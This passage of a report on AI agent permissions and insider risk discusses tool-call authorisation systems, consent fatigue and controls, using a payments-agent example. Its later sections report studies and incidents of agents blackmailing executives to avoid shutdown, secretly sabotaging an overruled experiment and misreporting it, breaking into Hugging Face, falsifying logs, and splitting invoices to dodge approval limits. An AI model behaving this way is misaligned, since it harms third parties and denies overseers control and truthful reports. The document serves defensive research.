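If no such plan exists, the agent can request a limited extension, propose a lesser result or ask the user to clarify the goal. Zhou and Zhang also suggest authorising a limited exploration separately, because finding out which plan will work may take less access than carrying it out. Test case A then has a reasonable solution:

1. At the start, the agent may read the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery notes for that order. It can't pay.
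2. If a delivery note lists the extra items, the agent stops looking.
3. If not, the agent sends the buyer a message asking whether the price changed. The buyer can answer, or can grant a ten-minute search of the mailbox for messages that mention the order number.
4. Once the clerk has confirmed the explanation, the agent receives permission to queue one payment of 3,200 euros for this invoice.

The agent never holds all five permissions at once, and in most cases it probably never accesses the mailbox. The drawback is that the buyer may not reply until the next day.

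Permission for one step doesn't cover the next. Zhou and Zhang's assistant needs separate authority to read a record, to disclose it to a hosted service, to share a draft with another agent and to send the result outside the organisation. The payments agent may be allowed to read a delivery note, but if the note is a scanned image, the agent needs separate permission to use an outside company's text-recognition service, because doing so discloses the note to that company. The buyer's consent to a mailbox search doesn't let the agent quote the buyer's messages to the supplier.

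### Progent: rules for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checking program between the agent and its tools. It authorises each call, which Mellafe Zuvic found that three popular toolkits don't do by default. A rule names a tool and limits the values the agent may pass to it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In simplified notation, the opening rules for test case A might be:

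```
allow read_invoice         when invoice = "2026-3340"
allow read_purchase_order  when order = "PO-5127"
allow read_delivery_notes  when order = "PO-5127"
```

In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. An SMT solver, a program that tests logical statements, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they wouldn't, Progent adopts them automatically, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. For example, if an earlier rule let the agent message any employee and the purchase order reveals the buyer's name, Progent can narrow that rule to the buyer without asking anyone. A rule that opens the mailbox would expand the agent's permissions, so it needs approval, whether an honest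 discrepancy or a forged invoice prompted it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

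Those tests assumed a careless user who accepted every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer would probably have little to do.

That 6% may be too optimistic for the accounts department. For AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start so that agents could gather information freely. In test case A, the hard decision is what the agent may read, and a company that treated each new source as an expansion would see more requests. The main tests also used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to mislead. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

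*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver now detects any such change, but someone still has to reject it. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only calls its rules already allow.

### MiniScope: permissions from a proposed plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) has the agent submit its plan before it receives any permissions. A solver finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the planned calls. The user then approves any scope the agent doesn't yet have, and can do so once, for the session or permanently. A separate checker holds the user's real credentials and blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

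To compare scopes, MiniScope counts the API methods each one allows, and treats that number as the scope's cost. If x(v) is 1 when the solver selects scope v and 0 when it doesn't, the solver has to

**minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)**

while covering every planned call. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total. In Google Calendar, for example, services accept more than one chain of scopes for 24 of the 37 methods.

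Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They gave language models the same plans as MiniScope's solver and had them choose the scopes. Commercial models found the best set for 70–83% of requests, and open models for 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. The solver also identified six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, was advertised only for reading mail but requested permission to change and delete it.

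The evidence that MiniScope makes agents safer is weaker than the evidence for Progent, because Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks it blocked or how many tasks agents completed. They offer an argument and a worked example, in which a user asks the agent to answer an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's revised plan requires full access to Gmail, and the user refuses when they see this. The refusal prevents the deletion, but it also stops the agent from sending the reply.

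MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. If the payments agent proposes to search the buyer's mailbox, the solver finds the narrowest scope for reading mail, which may still give access to all the buyer's messages. It doesn't look for a plan that would use the delivery note instead.

Even a fixed task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to mail, files and directories, at least two sets of permissions were sufficient and neither contained the other. The figure for Google was about 3%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables rather than observing agents at work, so real rates may differ.

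An agent that needs to read basic information about a project in Google's BigQuery database can use either a scope that covers 286 methods, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that covers 565 methods across many more services. The 286-method scope is smaller by MiniScope's count, but a company that worries more about damage than disclosure would prefer the read-only one. Xu also had six frontier models choose between permission sets. The models nearly always picked a set from which nothing could be removed, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

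### What happens when people approve every step

Both systems leave the difficult decisions to a person, as most agent products do. In August 2026, NIST warned that relying too heavily on human approval causes consent fatigue. It compared the problem to an attack in which a thief sends login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. Users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading. This also makes the log less reliable, because it records their approval of actions they never considered.

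The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

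The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also used the result to promote auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that reviews each action) replaces most prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But fatigue probably explains why the testers got worse as the session went on, since low stakes alone don't account for the decline.

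Users also turn off the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A company that relies on human approval should check whether its staff have turned off any prompts.

### Fewer approvals, or one for the whole plan

Defenders of human approval can reply that these figures are evidence only against constant approval. If the payments agent handles 400 invoices a night with ten tool calls each, asking about every call would produce 4,000 prompts. If it asks only when it can't explain a discrepancy, and that happens with one invoice in fifty, the clerk gets eight. *SemaClaw* (2026) applies a simple version of this idea, in which an agent's internal tools run freely and anything that reaches outside needs consent each time.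 That rule suits accounts work poorly, since reading a delivery note and changing a bank account would both require a prompt. It would be better to require approval only for steps that are hard to reverse, such as a payment to a new account, or that open a sensitive source.

Users could instead approve a plan once. NIST mentions "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue, and Anthropic's figures offer some support for the idea. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual requests. They evidently read plans more critically, although many may reject a plan because they want different code rather than because it is unsafe.

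Plans are hard to approve in advance when an agent learns as it works. A plan to "investigate the discrepancy" permits almost anything, while a list of exact steps may be out of date after the agent reads the first delivery note. A conditional plan is more useful. For example, the agent could check the delivery notes, then ask the buyer, and pay up to 3,200 euros if either explains the difference. It would need further approval only for something outside the plan, much as Progent requests approval only when permissions would expand. Zhou and Zhang add that an approval request should explain what extra access it would give and whether a less intrusive route exists. The buyer could then see that answering one question would make the mailbox search unnecessary.

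A company could also give the routine approvals to a classifier, as Anthropic does. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as having the user's consent, for example because the user had approved a similar action before. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

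### Harmful combinations of permitted calls

Suppose the buyer lets the agent search the mailbox, and the agent finds a message saying that the company would pay up to 3,400 euros. The agent then emails the supplier to ask about the invoice and mentions the figure. It had permission to read the message and to write to the supplier, so a system that checks each call separately would allow both. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore treats correct authorisation of each call and least privilege over a whole task as different properties.

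A system that keeps a history of an agent's actions can block the email by requiring approval before an agent that has read internal mail writes to outsiders. Zhou and Zhang describe several such designs. SEAgent searches a graph of agents' interactions for forbidden patterns, and VIGIL checks the order of events and how values pass from one call to another. Bounded Agents tracks a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions, but its guarantee depends on someone having written adequate restrictions. All these systems can also check only the calls they observe, so the rule would not stop an agent from emailing the supplier through an unmonitored tool.

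A company can instead prevent the combination. Noyan proposes a list of permissions that no agent may hold together, alongside a ceiling for each role and a classifier that examines the current task. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) extends the analysis to permissions spread over several agents in an organisation, which a check on one agent's calls would miss. These methods are simpler to enforce than rules based on an agent's history, but more restrictive, because an agent that needs both permissions for a legitimate task can't have them. PORTICO, one of the systems in Rashidi's survey, can ease this conflict by withdrawing a permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of the task that needed it. The payments agent could lose access to the mailbox before it gained the right to email the supplier, though it might still remember what it had read.

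Budgets can limit combinations of actions whose amounts add up. A running total for each invoice would catch a split payment, but only if every agent draws on the same total. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent reserve its share before acting, and that the system check and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both see 3,200 euros available and both pay.

If the connection fails before the bank answers, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Ordinary software would retry with the same reference number, which lets the bank recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead change its plan and pay through another tool, so the request looks new to the bank. The company could attach the reservation to the invoice, which stays the same whichever tool the agent uses, and keep the money reserved until the bank confirms whether the payment went through.

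### Testing whether a fixed list is enough

A company could test how predictable its agent's needs are by giving it a read-only copy of the company's records and several hundred old invoice discrepancies that clerks have already resolved, then recording which permissions each run uses. It should repeat some invoices, since the agent may take different steps the second time. If the combined list of permissions stopped growing after the first fifty invoices and stayed short, the company could fix the permissions in advance and do without most of the mechanisms described here. If the list kept growing while each run used only a small part of it, a fixed list would be either too broad or too narrow.

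The company could then process the same invoices, with some forgeries added, under each of three arrangements, which are a fixed list of permissions, a predicted ceiling and permissions granted in stages. Zhou and Zhang want such tests to count excess permissions even when no run used them, because a run can succeed without using the dangerous access it was given. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also proposes measuring delay and the burden on users. The people who approve requests should receive a few bad requests without warning, as Anthropic's testers did.

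Using only its initial rules, Progent reduced attackers' success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the clear goals in many users' requests. A short, fixed list of permissions would probably be enough for a task with a clear goal, such as paying an invoice that matches its order. Explaining a missing 300 euros is more open-ended, so an agent doing that kind of work will probably need permissions that can grow.

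## Whether agents misuse access in the way human insiders do

In test case C, the payments agent wrongly splits a 12,000-euro invoice into three payments to clear a backlog on time. Each payment falls within the clerk's limit, so the agent needs no extra permissions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes this kind of harm to a combination of authorised actions, not to any single one. Auditors have long had controls for human clerks who do the same. How well those controls work on an agent depends partly on whether agents misuse access for the reasons people do.

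### What two controls would reveal about the split invoice

Separation of duties is the traditional control. The manager must approve any payment the clerk isn't allowed to make alone. But the payment system applies this rule to each payment separately, so the manager never receives a request. If the company required a second approval for every payment, the manager would receive three requests for 4,000 euros each, perhaps hours apart and among dozens of others. The manager could easily approve all three unless each request showed the invoice's total.

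A behavioural monitor has the whole sequence of payments but may not detect the problem. If it compares amounts with the agent's past payments, 4,000 euros is normal. If it groups payments by invoice, it can flag the second payment. It might flag the first too if it also checks the agent's written reasoning and finds a remark that the manager's approval would take too long.

To prevent a repeat, the company also needs to know why the agent split the invoice, because it would respond differently to an agent rushing to meet a deadline than to one working against the company.

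### Blackmail in a simulated company

In the best-known experiment on the subject, from June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. Each model played "Alex", an agent that could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval. In one scenario, Alex learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. In another, a supposed competitor asked for confidential blueprints. Alex had a trusted employee's access and could blackmail the executive just by reading and sending email.

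The researchers varied whether the agent was threatened with replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans. In one such conflict, Alex had instructions to serve American interests and the company adopted a more global strategy. With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. With only the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 did so in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. With only a conflict of goals, every model leaked the blueprints, at rates from 4% to 100%.

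Without either pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the blueprints once in 100 runs. Access and opportunity alone therefore rarely led to misuse. This resembles the usual account of human insiders, in which something has to push a trusted employee into wrongdoing.

But the researchers had closed off the honest options. Emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody more senior was available. The researchers had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often a deployed agent would blackmail anyone. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

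Rules in the prompt reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it said the situation was real, and 6.5% when it said it was in a test. Those statements may not reflect what drove its behaviour, but a gap that large is a concern for any company that tests an agent before giving it access.

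### How newer models behave

The 2025 rates no longer describe the leading developers' models. In repeat tests of the same scenarios, recent Claude and GPT models almost never blackmailed, leaked information or took the most harmful option, though some DeepSeek and Gemini models still did so in most runs. Part of the improvement may come from models recognizing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, identified the blackmail scenario as a test and then refused. The scenario had also been public for about a year, so newer models may have learned about it in training.

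In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, an agent does research at an AI company and has objected to an experiment. The project leader tells it the decision is final and restricts its right to post in the discussion. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. In one run, it replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted the change only when the leader asked detailed questions.

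Secret sabotage was rare in the other 11 models, with one case in 220 runs, but open interference was common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 11 of 20 runs but told the team each time. The same permissions allow both kinds of interference, but a team can reverse open interference the same day.

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so in this scenario it didn't behave noticeably better when it suspected a test. A company can't simply assume that an agent will behave better or worse in real use than in testing.

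In another scenario, closer to accounting work, the founder of a failed startup asks an agent to tidy the company's files, which record a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder. DeepSeek V4 altered records in a way that could hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In the runs where the agent altered records, it was an accomplice to a disloyal human insider, and an obedient agent may be easier to persuade than a human colleague.

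GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake. In one run, it used the founder's laptop to warn investors after the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues think it should instead have refused to continue, because an agent that wrongly reports a crime can do serious harm.

These rates also need careful interpretation because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, adjusted them to particular models and ran each model only 20 times. The results show that the behaviour recurs, but not which company's agent is safest.

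### Escalation channels and announced audits

Wiser Human, a research organisation, tested insider-risk measures on AI agents. It ran Anthropic's blackmail scenario on ten models and added measures such as a compliance bulletin and an escalation channel where the agent could raise a problem. The measures draw on situational crime prevention, which tries to change the circumstances that make a crime attractive instead of changing the offender. The best mitigation reduced the average blackmail rate from 38.7% to 0.85% without retraining.

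This is a larger improvement than Anthropic got from a simple prohibition with Claude Opus 4, although the two experiments used different sets of models. The likely reason is that the original scenario gave Alex no honest way to object, whereas an escalation channel does. If so, many of the models were not particularly inclined to blackmail people when something else might work. But a conspicuous compliance notice may also have made the scenario look more like a test. The result comes from one scenario, and a real escalation channel is useful only if somebody responds to the concerns raised.

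Employers also deter staff by telling them that auditors may check their work. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 study from the ICML machine learning conference, tested this on Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The prompt stated the chance of an audit as 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. The rate of harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated chance rose.

Two further results make this look less like human deterrence. When the prompt described the situation as a behavioural evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4 improved as much as it did under a high chance of an audit. R1 improved somewhat and Claude Opus 4 hardly at all. For at least one model, then, an audit notice may work just as a sign that someone is watching. The researchers also told the models that misbehaviour would cost engineers their jobs or get other agents deactivated. The models generally acknowledged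 these consequences, but their behaviour didn't change consistently.

A truthful sentence about audits is easy to add, so a company might as well include one, but it shouldn't replace a limit in the payment system. If an agent misbehaved in 80% of runs, a reduction of 49 percentage points would still leave it misbehaving in 31%.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an isolated test environment when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Each agent had its own sandbox and a credential for an internal store of software packages, which many agents shared. The agents had no permission to use the internet, administer the store, contact one another or enter Hugging Face's systems.

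The agents got around all these limits. They communicated through the package store, reached the internet, found other people's exposed credentials and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's investigation also found an earlier message board, which agents had built in May using only the valid credential they shared. The message board was a clear case of misusing authorised access, and no permission check would have blocked it.

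Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

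Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were told to exploit couldn't produce the required result. They looked for a way to cheat, and believed that a scoring program would read their records and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked, but OpenAI wasn't using one.

In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the research to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, and these agents may have treated messages from their peers as instructions. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate that possibility.

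### Incidents involving Claude

Anthropic's models also entered real systems without authorisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from evaluations that an outside partner built. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with its partner. An agent that accepted the description would have had some reason to treat a real target as part of the exercise. An insider-threat investigator might put much of the blame on whoever configured the test.

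That explanation is weaker for a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and tasked it with retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

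Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, evaded limits in its own tool for fetching web pages, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

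On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing through a form on the Philadelphia police department's website, claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out filling in forms. The police marked the tip as spam.

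The agents' legitimate access differed a good deal from case to case:

| Incident | Access the agents held | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A sandbox and a shared credential for an internal package store | Permission to use the internet, administer the store or enter Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents | A test environment with an internet connection that nobody intended | Permission to enter the real systems they reached |
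| UK AI Security Institute's test | A simulated network and deliberate internet access | Permission to act on people and organisations outside the test |
| Restricted data | A tool for fetching web pages | The token or payment that the data's owner required |
| Philadelphia tip | Permission to perform tasks on web pages, and a form open to the public | Any real information about the case |

### Inside one organisation and outside another

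The agents in the Hugging Face incident were insiders to OpenAI but intruders to Hugging Face, much as an employee who uses an office computer to break into another company is an insider only to the employer. Pistillo and colleagues define insider risk in terms of misused authorised access, which covers what the agents did with OpenAI's package store but not what they did at Hugging Face, which had never authorised them to do anything. Only Hugging Face's defences against outsiders could have stopped them there.

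OpenAI could have treated the agents as insiders, since it had given them their access and could have withdrawn it. But the usual definitions of an insider threat concern harm to the insider's own organisation or to national security. A monitoring team that followed these definitions closely might watch for stolen company data and pay little attention to an agent attacking somebody else.

The word "insider" fits the Philadelphia case even less well, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wasn't an insider at the police department and used a form open to the public. The term is useful for deciding who must supervise an agent, but it poorly describes the agent's relation to everyone it can affect.

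The payments agent is an insider to the company but an outsider to its bank and suppliers. If the payment system refused a request, the agent might find a supplier's password in an old email and try it on the supplier's portal. The company's records of its own systems could look normal, so the company should also log and limit the agent's connections to other organisations.

### Many copies with shared tendencies

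The Hugging Face incident is the most dramatic evidence that copies of an agent share their flaws. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. A copy of the METR and Redwood report on the LessWrong forum quotes an exception, an agent that called the attack malicious and decided not to participate.

That rate partly reflects recruitment, because the agents read the same messages and many had the same kind of impossible task. Copies vary more when they have no contact with each other. Claude Mythos 5, for example, exceeded its task in nine of 43 runs. Copies seem equally likely to misbehave in a given situation, but chance and small differences in the situation affect what each one does.

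This matters for separation of duties. Suppose two copies check each invoice independently, and each has a probability p of accepting a forged one. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept it is:

**P(both accept) = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

If each copy accepts 10% of forged invoices and their errors are unrelated, both accept the same forgery one time in 100. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, this rises to 5.5 in 100. If it is 1, it rises to 10 in 100, and the second copy catches nothing the first misses. A company can measure the overlap by giving both copies the same few hundred forged invoices. It should then replace one copy with a different model or a person and see how many fewer forgeries get past both checks.

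Human conspirators also have to trust each other, which makes large conspiracies difficult. The agents at OpenAI cooperated with surprisingly little concern for their own results. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

### Nothing to lose

An agent may be open to influence even though it has no career. At OpenAI, some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little of their budget left that could run the risky experiments. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had no score left to lose. The agents evidently treated a task's score as worth protecting, much as an employee might treat a bonus.

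The audit experiment is the best test so far of whether agents respond to the prospect of being caught, and its results are mixed. A clearer version would separate detection from its consequences by telling some agents that an auditor will read their work but take no action, others that a failed audit will cancel the task's score, and others only that the behaviour is forbidden. If all three groups improved equally, the notices would be working as reminders of the rules, and sanctions would be unnecessary. If only the second group improved, agents would be responding to the penalty, which would make them more like employees than most people assume.

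### More records and slow reactions

The evidence clearly supports the claim that companies can monitor agents more fully than they can monitor people. Wijk and colleagues had the records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. No employer could examine its staff's thoughts and actions on that scale, and none would be allowed to.

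But complete records don't guarantee a timely response. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to agents using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. On 5 July, OpenAI shut down the store after finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Tests resumed on 7 July with a fresh store and new restrictions. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity from the later attack until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. Human insider-threat teams make the same mistake when they treat each warning as a separate technical fault.

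Agents can also tamper with the records of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% made some entries show a different command from the one that ran. These were small tests aimed at the imagined scoring program, not at people, but they suggest that a company should collect its log outside any environment the agent can change.

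Companies will often need another model to read so many records, and that model may itself be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was no. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when it was told that a correct label would be used to train such refusals away, and in 16.7% when the consequence was reversed. With the original consequence and a stricter definition, the rate of wrong labels fell to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label.

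A fixed rule for the most dangerous actions avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a compromise in which a classifier detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Zeal and grievance

In most of these incidents, the agents did too much while trying to complete a task. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing score, Claude Haiku 4.5 was completing an example exercise, and the payments agent in case C is trying to meet a deadline. None had a grievance against the organisation it harmed. This supports the view that overzealous pursuit of a task is a more common cause than grievance, at least among the cases companies have disclosed. However, most of these cases come from tests that rewarded persistence, and ordinary office work may produce a different mix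 of causes.

Some cases look more like resentment. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment after a manager overruled it and restricted its posting rights. Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident in which an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent was trying to make the maintainer reverse the decision, so even this may have been an attempt to finish a task, though the same behavior from an employee would be reported to human resources.

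Not all human insiders are driven by grievance either. The companies that Trellix surveyed attributed more incidents to carelessness and accidents than to deliberate abuse, and employees also break rules to meet deadlines. People and agents therefore probably differ only in the proportion of incidents due to each cause, but nobody has comparable counts for both.

Researchers could run an experiment based on case C, giving an agent several hundred invoices above the clerk's limit. They would vary whether it had a tight deadline, whether it could reach the manager, and whether earlier messages had insulted it or announced its replacement. They could give office workers the same simulated job. If the agent split invoices mainly when it had a deadline and couldn't reach the manager, companies should change their instructions and approval processes. If insults or the threat of replacement mattered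 as much, companies would need to look for something like grievance after all. The deadline seems likely to have the larger effect, given how well escalation channels worked in the blackmail scenario.

### How to handle the 12,000-euro invoice

The company doesn't have to wait for that experiment to fix case C. The most important change is to compare the clerk's limit with the total on the invoice instead of the amount of each payment. A running total would stop the agent only at the second payment, but a rule based on the invoice's total stops the first:

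```
user=clerk agent=payments-agent/17 action=queue_payment invoice=2026-3355
amount=4000 invoice_total=12000 result=held reason=manager_approval_required
```

An agent trying to meet its deadline might then ask the supplier to replace the invoice with three smaller ones. The payment system should also add up the invoices for each purchase order. A monitor can look for less obvious versions of this, such as new invoices that add up to a cancelled one, and hold them until a person has checked them.

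The company should also remove the agent's reason to look for a way around the rule. It should let the agent send the invoice to the manager, or to a deputy when the manager is away. The clerk should tell the agent that an invoice counts as dealt with once it is waiting for approval. The agent can then finish its work by Friday without paying the invoice. If neither the manager nor the deputy has answered by then, the supplier gets its 12,000 euros the following week.
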